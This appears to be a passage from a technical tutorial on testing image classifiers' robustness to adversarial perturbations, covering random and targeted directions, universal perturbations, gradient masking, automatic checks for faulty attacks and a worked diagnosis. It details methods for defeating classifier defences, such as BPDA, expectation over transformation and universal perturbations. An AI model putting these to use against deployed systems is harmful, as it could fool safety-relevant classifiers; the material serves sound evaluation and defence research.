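In the invented classifier, the wrong class fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the input is at (2, 0). A change straight towards the centre makes the decision wrong between sizes 1 and 3, after which the input comes out on the far side of the disc. In a direction 20 degrees to one side, the decision is wrong only between sizes 1.15 and 2.61. A line from the input at an angle θ to the direction of the centre passes the centre at a distance of 2·sin θ, so it reaches the disc only if θ is at most 30 degrees on either side. Only 60 of the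 360 degrees, or one sixth of all directions, can therefore produce an error.

| Size of change | Directions wrong at exactly this size | Directions wrong at this size or a smaller one | Can any change up to this size flip the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | No |
| 1.2 | 12.4% | 12.4% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 16.1% | 16.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 16.1% | 16.7% | Yes |
| 2.5 | 12.4% | 16.7% | Yes |
| 3.5 | 0% | 16.7% | Yes |

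As the size of the change grows, the error rate at that exact size rises and then falls back to zero, so a tester who tried only changes of size 3.5 would find no errors. Robust accuracy cannot rise again as ε grows, because it counts every change of size up to ε. Networks with catastrophic overfitting can behave like the disc.

The share of harmful directions also depends on the number of features. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is at distance 1 from the input. In three dimensions, 6.7% of directions reach the ball. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, fewer than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ do, so random sampling has practically no chance of finding the ball, even though the minimal perturbation still has size 1.

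### How far random directions have to go

A flat boundary is much easier to hit, because half of all directions eventually reach it. Let D be the distance from the input to the boundary and n the direction straight towards it, with length 1. A step of size t in another direction v, also of length 1, brings the input t·(v·n) closer to the boundary, where v·n is the cosine of the angle between the two. Following the line both ways, the tester crosses the boundary at size

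t = D / |v·n|.

If v is random and there are d features, v·n is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A normal variable lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its mean half the time, so

median t ≈ D·√d / 0.67.

For d = 3,072, the median crossing distance is about 82 times the minimum. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 575 times the minimum. Trying more lines reduces the distance only slowly. With 3,072 features, the shortest crossing among 100 random lines is typically 20 times the minimum, and among a million lines it is still 11 times.

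*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this rule to an adversary who can search for the worst change, but only within a random subspace, meaning all combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The direction n has a component of length about √(m/d) inside such a subspace, so the smallest change there that flips the decision is about √(d/m) times the true minimum. If m is 1% of d, the adversary needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

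Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, one for handwritten digits, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 inputs each. In subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. For a single random line, they showed one example, a picture of a cauliflower that needed very visible noise before the network classified it as an artichoke. Their proof for curved boundaries also requires a much flatter boundary for one line than for a subspace of 31 dimensions, so the factor of 82 has less support than the rule for subspaces. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* extends the theory to other kinds of noise, such as sparse noise and the rounding of values.

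Large changes can also push inputs out of their valid range. If the smallest change that flips the decision has length 0.1, a change 82 times as large moves each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which pushes many dark and bright pixels out of range. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) counted only crossings at valid pictures. For an ordinary network, that could leave as few as 40% of the sampled directions, even though they came from subspaces where the boundary was unusually close.

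### What errors under noise say about the worst case

The same geometry can turn an error rate under noise into an estimate of the minimal perturbation. Suppose a tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The noise moves the input towards or away from a flat boundary by a normal amount with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie at

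D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example in which the noise has σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues tested this on real networks. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the distance to that error was close to the distance expected for a flat boundary. They conclude that adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors under noise, and that explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary. This contradicts the early suspicion of Szegedy and colleagues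 that adversarial examples were isolated.

They also use a theorem that holds for a wrong region of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies is wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But the theorem only limits the distance to an error from the noisy copies, which may be far from the original picture. It also gives no limit when μ is zero, as it would be for the ball in 3,072 dimensions.

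They also report cases where the estimate fails. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the estimate predicted an error at distance 0.246. A search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An untargeted search found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. A flat boundary that close would turn about 38% of the noisy copies into indris, so this boundary probably bends away. For a digit network trained against small changes, the nearest errors found were farther away than predicted, because the network had become more robust to those changes but no better under noise.

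Errors under noise are therefore good evidence that much smaller harmful changes exist, but a lack of errors is weak evidence against such changes, because noise can miss a harmful region that a directed search would find.

### Directions worth testing on purpose

The gradient at the input takes the least computation to test, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the distance to the boundary along this direction is close to the minimum from a full search, the boundary is probably nearly flat along the way. If it is much larger, the path that follows the gradient bends. For the ellipse that DeepFool approached from (3, 2), the line along the first gradient never reaches the wrong class.

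Testing the direction towards every other class shows which confusions an adversary can cause most easily. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign is more dangerous than turning it into a yield sign, and the size of the smallest change overall doesn't show which mistake results. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the distances to target classes on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, each at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Some target classes took much larger changes than others, but no pair of classes was out of reach in practice.

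The extra change needed to reach a chosen class shrank as the resolution rose, partly because change was measured as the mean squared change per pixel value. For the most robust networks on the food pictures, the mean squared change that flipped 90% of pictures without a chosen target fell about sixfold from the lowest resolution to the highest. The corresponding ℓ2 size rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. The ratio of targeted to untargeted size, which avoids this problem, also fell in most cases, with exceptions mainly at the highest resolutions.

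Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of features grows, assuming that the inputs of each class spread out over the space of possible images. Their own measurements show that real classes occupy a tiny part of that space, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

If a classifier correctly labels both an input and a real example of another class, the line from the input to the example must cross a decision boundary. If the line crosses very early, the classifier stops predicting the original class long before the picture resembles the other one. A late crossing may not be an error, since the picture is by then a blend of the two. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the boundary along such lines and in adversarial and random directions, using handwritten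 digits. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction, further away towards the nearest digit of another class, and furthest in random directions.

They also measured the distance between the boundaries of two separately trained models along the same line. One neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the harmful direction, and another network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. An adversary who knows only a substitute model can use these gaps to estimate how far past the minimum change to go.

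### One direction for every input

A universal perturbation is a single change that flips the decision on most inputs. An adversary computes it once and adds it to any picture, without a new search. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one by going through a set of pictures in turn:

1. Add the current shared change to the next picture.
2. If the label stays the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that flips it, and add this to the shared change.
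3. If the shared change is now over the size limit, shrink it back.
4. Repeat the whole pass until the shared change flips enough of the pictures.

With 10,000 training pictures and an ℓ2 limit of 2,000 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the resulting changes flipped the labels of 82% to 90% of new ImageNet pictures across six networks. The ℓ2 limit is about 4% of the length of an average picture. The flip rates include pictures that the network had already misclassified. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness steps, the change built for VGG-19 flipped the labels of more than half of the pictures on each of the other five networks.

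The universal perturbation flipped 85% of pictures on one of the networks, while random perturbations of the same ℓ2 size flipped only 10%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the minimal perturbations of many pictures. These cluster in a low-dimensional subspace, so the boundaries near different pictures face in similar directions. Random vectors from the 100 leading dimensions of that subspace flipped 38% of new pictures.

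They estimate that a random change would have to be ten times as large as the universal one to flip the classifier's decision on a typical picture. The same estimate implies that the universal change is about 40 times as large as the smallest change that would flip that decision. A universal change therefore measures how much an adversary can do without computing anything for the particular input, which the minimum does not measure.

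### Restricted sets of directions

Some adversaries can make only certain kinds of change. If a camera or compression program blurs the picture before it reaches the classifier, fine patterns are lost, and the adversary has to use smooth ones. The tester can imitate this by splitting each change into frequencies, from low (broad gradients of brightness) to high (fine grain), and deleting the high ones after every step of the search.

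The rule for random subspaces gives a baseline for the result. Keeping the lowest 8 × 8 frequencies for each colour of a CIFAR-10 picture leaves 192 of 3,072 dimensions. A search in a random subspace of that size would need a change about four times the minimum. If the smooth search succeeds with a change of twice the minimum, the classifier is unusually sensitive to smooth patterns. If it needs ten times the minimum, most of the weakness is in finer detail.

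Harmful directions can occupy a very small subspace. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven dimensions out of 784 to which a network responds most strongly. Removing the part of the perturbations in those dimensions eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random dimensions made almost no difference. A structured subspace can also be harmful even if nobody chose it for the network's weakness there. Fawzi and colleagues built perturbations only from combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various places and scales, and still changed a picture's label without visibly altering the picture.

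Natural changes such as fog are directions too, and a defence can make a network less accurate under them. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of pictures correctly after a severe change of contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

### Maps of decisions around an input

A two-dimensional map shows some of this. The tester picks two perpendicular directions u and v, classifies x + a·u + b·v for a grid of values a and b, and colours each point by its class. This slice keeps the true distances within its plane, unlike a projection of many dimensions onto a page, but it shows nothing outside that plane.

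Suppose again that the wrong class fills a ball in three dimensions, with the input two units from the ball's centre and one unit from the nearest error. A map of the plane through the input, perpendicular to the line from the input to the centre, contains no errors, however far it extends. With 3,072 features and a flat boundary, a map of two random directions typically shows the boundary about 39 times farther from the input than it really is.

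Many maps therefore use one harmful direction and one random one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) draws such maps for several ImageNet networks, using the gradient of one of them, VGG-16, as the harmful direction in every map. It also finds that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, so a map along VGG-16's gradient can make another network look safer than a map along its own gradient would.

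A random second axis also tends to make the boundary look too flat. Fawzi and colleagues used maps of this kind to argue that boundaries have little curvature. Paiton and colleagues later measured the curvature directly and found it notably larger within subspaces of harmful directions than within random ones. Testers should therefore report how they chose both axes, use the same scale on each, and mark on the map where the pictures leave the valid range.

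### Counting harmful directions

A tester may also want to know how many independent ways there are to cause an error. The usual count is the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all give a wrong decision at size ε. For a flat boundary at distance D, it follows from simple geometry. If k perpendicular directions share the work equally, each has a component of 1/√k towards the boundary and reaches it at size D·√k. The count is therefore

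k = (ε / D)², rounded down,

and at most d. In the spam filter of the first section, the boundary is 1.6 away from the email. Two perpendicular directions can both reach it at size 2.26, each at 45 degrees to the shortest route.

Tramèr and colleagues used this construction on digit networks with changes of ℓ2 size 5, about 0.18 per pixel. On average, they found 44 perpendicular directions per input that fooled the network, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same size, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With a pair of convolutional networks, the kind most common for images, the averages were 15 and 2.

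A count of harmful directions means little without the size of the change, ε, because doubling ε quadruples the count for a flat boundary. An average count can also hide large differences between pictures. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) counted directions for 500 pictures on an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. At ℓ∞ sizes of 10 pixel-value steps or more, it found no harmful direction along the gradient for about 80% of pictures, and at least 90 directions for most of the rest. It attributes the lack of harmful directions in the first group to gradient masking.

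Paiton and colleagues counted differently. They searched for the smallest harmful change, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that both an ordinary network and one trained against ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 got right. The table gives the share of those pictures still classified correctly after a change of each size:

| ℓ2 size | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Hardened, 1st direction | Hardened, 10th direction |
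|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction flips 89% of the pictures at size 0.25, so the boundary must bend around the picture. If the boundaries were flat, an exact search would find at most nine harmful perpendicular directions, because ten classes give only nine boundaries with rival classes. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. For eight of the ten classes, the training also increased the variety of wrong classes near a picture, which is another reason to test every target class on a hardened network.

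### A protocol

The directions serve different purposes, so they need different numbers of trials:

| Direction | Trials | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Best from a full search | Several searches per input | The minimum |
| Gradient at the input | 1 per input | Whether the route to the boundary is straight |
| Random | 100 per input | Effect of noise and shape of the wrong region |
| Towards each other class | All classes if there are ten; with a thousand, the ten highest-scoring rivals and any dangerous ones | Which errors an adversary can choose |
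| Towards a real example | The nearest from each class tested | Where the classifier separates real inputs |
| Shared by all inputs | 1, built on one set of inputs and tested on another | Attacks that need no search for each input |
| Restricted subspace | 1 search per input and subspace | Adversaries who can make only certain changes |

For random directions under ℓ2, the tester should draw each entry from a standard normal distribution and divide the vector by its length, which makes all directions equally likely. Drawing each entry uniformly between −1 and 1 would favour diagonals. Under ℓ∞, the tester can give each feature a random plus or minus sign and change it by the full amount allowed. The tester should use the same directions for every classifier in a comparison.

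Along each line, the tester should move outwards in small steps and record every interval of sizes with wrong decisions, because starting at the largest size and halving could miss the disc. Once one step gives a right decision and the next a wrong one, the tester can safely use halving to locate the crossing between them. A hundred lines with 40 sizes each take 4,000 passes through the network per input, about as many queries as the smallest of Scionis and colleagues' ensembles. A tester with many inputs can run the random lines on a sample of the inputs.

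The report should give three results for each set of directions:

- The minimum, with the direction that produced it. For random lines this is only the best of those tried, and the full search should supply the overall figure.
- The distribution of crossing distances, such as the median and the 10th percentile, with the number of lines that left the valid range before any error.
- The share of directions that ever fail up to the largest size tried, separate from the share that fail at each exact size.

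If none of 100 random directions causes an error, up to about 3% of all directions could still cause one, at 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 does, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Neither figure puts a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error.

The random lines can also raise doubts about the search. Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 picture finds a minimum of 0.2, and the median random line crosses the boundary at 8, or 40 times as far. If the boundary were flat, a median of 8 would imply a minimum of about 0.1. Either the boundary curves around the picture, so that random lines meet it early, or the search missed a change half the size of the one it found.

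## Telling a weak classifier from a weak test

When a search finds a change that causes a wrong decision, a tester can confirm it by saving the altered input, measuring the change and running the classifier on it again. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either the classifier resists every change up to the size tested or the search missed one that works. A robustness–perturbation curve that stays high therefore needs more checking than one that falls quickly.

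Researchers have often skipped that checking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most published defences soon turn out to be much weaker than claimed. They estimate that for every ten papers that propose new defences, only one re-tests existing ones.

### How a fragile model can look strong

Most searches follow the gradient of the score or the loss. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes these searches fail even when small harmful perturbations exist.

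Suppose the invented spam filter, with its score of 3·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 5, now rounds each feature to one decimal place before it computes the score. Its decisions hardly change, and the ℓ∞ distance from the email at (3, 1) to a wrong decision only rises from 1.14 to 1.15. But a tiny change to a feature no longer changes the rounded value, so the gradient at the email is zero. A gradient search never leaves the starting point, and a tester who trusted it would wrongly conclude that no change gets the email through.

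Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, similarly replaces each colour value in a picture with a row of ones and zeros, which fills up like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An ordinary gradient search cannot work through this encoding because it changes in jumps, so they designed their own search. They also used that search for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and reported a robust accuracy of 80% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, or about 8/255.

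Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noticed a sign in the published results that the test was weak. Changes computed on a different network, which did not use the encoding, lowered the accuracy to 67%. A tester with full access could have used the same changes, so the search designed for the defence should have lowered it at least as far.

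Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when classifying a picture but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Robust accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, and from 50% to 0% for a version without adversarial training. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They attributed this to training only against a weak search, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

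They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their searches defeated six of these completely and one partially. They describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some steps, such as rounding or JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. The tester keeps the real step for classifying and uses a smooth substitute for the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the rounded spam filter, the substitute is simply the filter without rounding, which gives the gradient (3, 4) again.
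- Some classifiers make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice misleads the search on the next. The tester averages the gradient over many random choices, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence resized and padded pictures at random, and its inventors had dismissed a search over many random choices as computationally impossible. With averaging, its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.
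- Very long computations can make the gradient vanish or grow out of range. The tester can search over a different variable that avoids the long computation, or use a smooth substitute here too. A substitute lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans each picture with a second network before classifying it, from 46% to 9%.

A network can also learn to mask its gradient during training. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* describes networks whose gradient points the wrong way close to the input, although the network is unchanged further out. Catastrophic overfitting, covered in an earlier section, produces such networks.

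### Warning signs in a sweep

The clearest sign of a weak test is a robust accuracy that levels off above zero at very large ε. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey one. The classifier gives the grey picture one label, and with ten equally common classes that label is wrong for 90% of the pictures. A measured robust accuracy above 10% at ε = 0.5 therefore means the search failed. At ε = 1, any picture can become any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every picture the same label. The search can be checked by running it on a few inputs with no size limit. If it still fails on some of them, it needs repair.

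Random changes should not succeed where the gradient search has failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred inputs with a few hundred thousand random changes each. The tester starts with large changes, and after each success tries only smaller ones. Since random changes rarely flip a decision, even a few successes are strong evidence that the gradient search is weak.

Black-box searches should not beat white-box ones either, because a tester with full access can do everything an outsider can. The tester should compare the two input by input, since averages can hide individual failures. Useful black-box searches include one that uses the scores, one that uses only the final label, and one that transfers changes from a similar network, such as the same network without its defence. Label-only searches can take more than 100,000 queries per input, but few kinds of masking stop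 them.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, includes a version of this check. It flags a defence if Square, the random search in AutoAttack, leaves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient searches. But this check can miss a faulty test, especially when the classifier is randomised. Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences generally resisted query-based searches better than other defences did. For such a classifier, Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice. If the search still fails, the search is probably at fault. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness.

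If a one-step search beats a many-step one, the many-step search probably got stuck, took steps that were too large, or contains a programming error. The tester can plot one input's margin after each step. The margin should mostly fall, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step may help. It is normal for a one-step search to fail where a many-step search succeeds, which is why Carlini advises against relying on a one-step search alone.

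If results improve with more steps or restarts, the search stopped too early. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether more decisions flip. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient searches at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one known case took a million. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points to check that the choice makes little difference.

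Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries, which shows when further searching stops lowering accuracy. They regard a classifier that fails after 100 steps as more resistant than one that fails after 10. Athalye and colleagues disagree, because making the adversary compute for longer doesn't make the classifier more robust. Their view suits a robustness–perturbation curve, where only the size of the change is limited. The number of queries matters if the adversary must send each one to a monitored system, but then the tester should state the query limit.

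Finally, the search may return no successful change for many inputs, sometimes because the gradient is zero and sometimes because the software discarded a change that worked. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD programs in four widely used packages (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point they reached, even if only an earlier point had fooled the classifier.

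### Six automatic checks

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six checks that a program can run:

| Check | What the program does | When it reports a failure | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing gradient | Computes the gradient at the input | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Smooth substitute for the faulty step |
| 2. Unstable loss | Computes the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | The loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
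| 3. Discarded success | Looks back along the search path | An earlier point fooled the classifier but the last one did not | Return the best point |
| 4. Unfinished search | Tracks the best loss found so far | 1% or more of the total improvement came in the last 10 steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| 5. Wrong target | Runs the altered input on the complete classifier | It fools only the simplified version that the search used | Include every part of the defence in the search |
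| 6. Stuck search | Searches without a size limit | The search finds no error | A different loss |

For the fourth check, suppose the search lowers the best loss from 2.0 to 0.5 in 90 steps, then to 0.4 by step 100. The last ten steps contributed 0.1 of the total improvement of 1.6, or about 6%, so the search needs more steps.

Running the checks in this order saves work. The tester runs checks 1 and 2 on ten random inputs and fixes any failure before attacking the rest. After the full search, the tester runs checks 3, 4 and 5, and repeats the search on the affected inputs after each repair. If the search still fails for no apparent reason, running check 6 on ten inputs can show whether the search is stuck.

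Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on defences with known faults in their original tests. Each result comes from 100 inputs:

| Defence | Original robust accuracy | After repair | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | No usable gradient |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Noisy loss and discarded successes |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 10 steps instead of 100 |
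| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Search ignored the compression |

None of the checks reported a failure on two tests that the researchers considered sound, one of an ordinary network (0% robust accuracy) and one of an adversarially trained network (48%). These results show that the checks recognise known kinds of fault. They are weaker evidence that the checks would recognise new kinds, because the researchers knew beforehand which evaluations were wrong.

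They then tested six newer defences with the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. For every defence, the search without a size limit failed on at least two of ten inputs, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That may be too harsh for the accuracy at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues later used 12,000 queries per picture on a CIFAR-10 network by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose work was among the six, and found 61.9% accuracy at 8/255, the same as AutoAttack. The two teams may have tested different versions of the network, but the result suggests that a search can get stuck when the changes are huge and still work when they are small.

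### Building the search around the defence

A standard search with default settings was designed for older classifiers, and a new defence may stop it by accident. In an adaptive test, the tester studies how the finished defence works, considers what could defeat it, and changes the search accordingly. The original testers of the JPEG defence attacked the network without the compression and hoped that the changes would survive it, but most did not. An adaptive search includes the compression at every step, with a smooth substitute for its gradient.

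*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this work for thirteen defences. The researchers first read each paper and the defence's source code for reasons the defence might still fail, then designed an attack. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen papers appeared after the 2019 advice of Carlini and colleagues and overestimated their defences' robustness. The researchers allow that some versions of the underlying ideas might still help.

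An adaptive search can be faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend running a new search on a classifier that is known to be weak, because a search that fails there won't be useful on other classifiers. They also recommend removing the defence and attacking the remaining model. If the model still looks robust, some part of it that wasn't meant as a defence is probably blocking the search.

A classifier can pass the standard checks for gradient masking and still be masking its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although they miss some cases of masking. Athalye and colleagues had already made this reservation, and Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.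 Gradients that match human perception well don't prove robustness either. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a network with such gradients that had only very small robustness to attacks. It criticises how researchers test defences and urges them to try every plausible attack before claiming robustness.

The newest tools have the same limit. Scionis and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that their attack ensembles, which use only gradients, do not fairly test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Their method needs only a distance for each input, so they suggest adding black-box searches to the ensembles. Until that is done, a tester whose classifier rounds, compresses or randomises its inputs should run such searches separately and write an attack adapted to that classifier.

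### Odd curves that come from the classifier

A strange curve may be correct. For example, accuracy can drop sharply just beyond the size of change used in training, as an earlier section showed. If several different searches find the same drop, it is probably real. The altered inputs prove that the errors themselves are real.

Accuracy can also rise again as the changes get larger, even when the search is sound, if the tester tries only changes of exactly each size. The rise disappears once the tester counts each successful change at all larger sizes too.

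A plateau can be real if the adversary cannot change every feature. Suppose a mail filter blocks every message from a listed spammer, whatever the text. If the test changes only words, no search will get those messages through. The tester can confirm this by putting a listed address on a message that normally passes. The grey-picture argument does not apply here because it assumes that the adversary can change every feature.

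A classifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can also produce a plateau if the tester counts refusals as correct. The tester should count them separately and report how many unaltered inputs the classifier refuses.

### Rounding, clipping and preprocessing

Some odd results come from the test software. Saving a picture rounds its values to whole steps of 1/255, which can erase an ℓ2 change as well as a tiny ℓ∞ one. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by 0.46 of a step, so rounding removes it.

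Rounding also matters at the size limit. Athalye and colleagues use 0.031, which they equate with 8/256, while many others use 8/255, or 0.0314. A change of eight whole steps is within the 8/255 limit but just outside the 0.031 limit. If many inputs need exactly eight steps, the two limits can give quite different accuracies.

Clipping keeps values within their valid range. If the maximum is 1, a pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, so software that raises it by 0.05 without clipping tests an impossible picture. Software that clips the picture but still records a change of 0.05 overstates the change, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

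Preprocessing causes larger errors. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25. If the search adds a change of 8/255 after this step, the real picture has changed by only 2/255, and the curve is four times too wide. If the software also clips the scaled values to between 0 and 1, it damages the unaltered pictures, because scaled values can be negative or well above 1. The accuracy at ε = 0 then differs from the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

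The tester can check for all these cases by saving each altered input in the format the real system receives, reloading it, measuring its distance from the original and running it through the complete system. If rounding has undone a change, the tester can search only among values that the format can store.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

All numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts colour pictures into ten equally common classes with 90% ordinary accuracy. A tester runs PGD under ℓ∞ on 1,000 pictures, with 20 steps and one start. Robust accuracy is 47% at ε = 8/255, falls to 40% at ε = 0.5 and stays there up to ε = 1.

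This cannot be right. At 0.5, every picture can become the same grey one, so at most 100 pictures can keep their correct label. The search reports 400, so it has missed at least 300. The tester then works through the checks in order:

1. The accuracy at ε = 0 is 90%, as it should be. The tester replaces each picture with one that the classifier assigns to another class, and the test program counts every replacement as an error. The counting works.
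2. The gradient is exactly zero for four of ten random pictures. On these pictures, the correct class leads by more than 104 points of score. The loss depends on e raised to the negative of this lead, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero.
3. On the other six pictures, the loss varies by at most 2% under tiny random changes. Randomness is not the problem.
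4. The tester makes the search lower the margin instead of raising the loss, because the margin does not involve such tiny numbers. Robust accuracy at 8/255 drops to 19%, but 3% of pictures still survive at ε = 0.5.
5. The software had discarded successes on those last pictures. Returning the best point brings the accuracy at 0.5 to zero, and the accuracy at 8/255 to 18%.
6. Many searches were still improving in their last ten steps. With 100 steps the accuracy at 8/255 is 14%, and with 200 steps and ten random starts it is 13%. Doubling the steps again changes nothing.
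7. A random search and changes transferred from a similar network flip no picture that the gradient search missed. The saved pictures still fool the classifier after reloading, and none exceeds its size limit.

| ε | First test | After changing the loss | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| 4/255 | 58% | 40% | 34% |
| 8/255 | 47% | 19% | 13% |
| 16/255 | 41% | 6% | 2% |
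| 0.5 | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 0% |

Both the first test and the classifier were weak. The classifier withstands changes of 8/255 on at most 13% of the 1,000 pictures, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. A stronger search could still lower that figure.

The plateau alone did not prove this. It showed that the search failed at ε = 0.5, but the missed pictures might have needed large changes to flip them. If the repaired search had removed the plateau but accuracy at ε = 8/255 had stayed at 47%, the original test would have been faulty and the classifier still fairly robust.

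### Patterns, causes and deciding checks

| Pattern | Possible causes | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off above zero at very large ε | Stuck search; fixed features; refusals counted as correct | Search without a size limit, then test a real input of another class that the adversary could submit |
| Random changes flip inputs that the gradient search missed | Masked gradient; faulty search | Inspect the gradient on those inputs and repair the search |
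| Black-box search beats white-box search | Masked gradient; search that ignores part of the defence | Use a smooth substitute or averaged gradients on the complete classifier |
| One step beats many steps | Steps too large; stuck search; programming error | Plot the margin after each step and try smaller steps |
| Accuracy falls with more steps or restarts | Search stopped too early | Keep doubling the steps until the result settles |
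| No change found for many inputs | Zero gradient; discarded successes; robust inputs | Compute the gradient and look back along the search path |
| Accuracy rises with ε | Failed search at the larger size; wrong region that ends | Carry successful smaller changes over to larger sizes |
| Sudden drop just beyond one size | Training at that size; rounding at the limit | Repeat with another search and measure the saved inputs |
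| Accuracy at ε = 0 differs from ordinary accuracy | Wrong clipping or preprocessing | Run unaltered inputs through the test program |

### What a report must state

Most items on this list follow the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues. Other people can judge a test only if the report gives:

- the adversary's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, with the norm, the largest size and the reason for choosing them
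- the exact classifier tested, including preprocessing and random steps, with its code and weights if possible
- the number of inputs, how the tester chose them, the ordinary accuracy and the share of refusals
- every search used, with its steps, step size, restarts and queries, and how the tester adapted it to the defence
- the whole curve down to zero, based on the smallest change that any search found for each input
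- the number of inputs on which every search failed, and the largest size tried on them
- the results of the checks, including those that revealed a fault, and the altered inputs in the format that the real system receives
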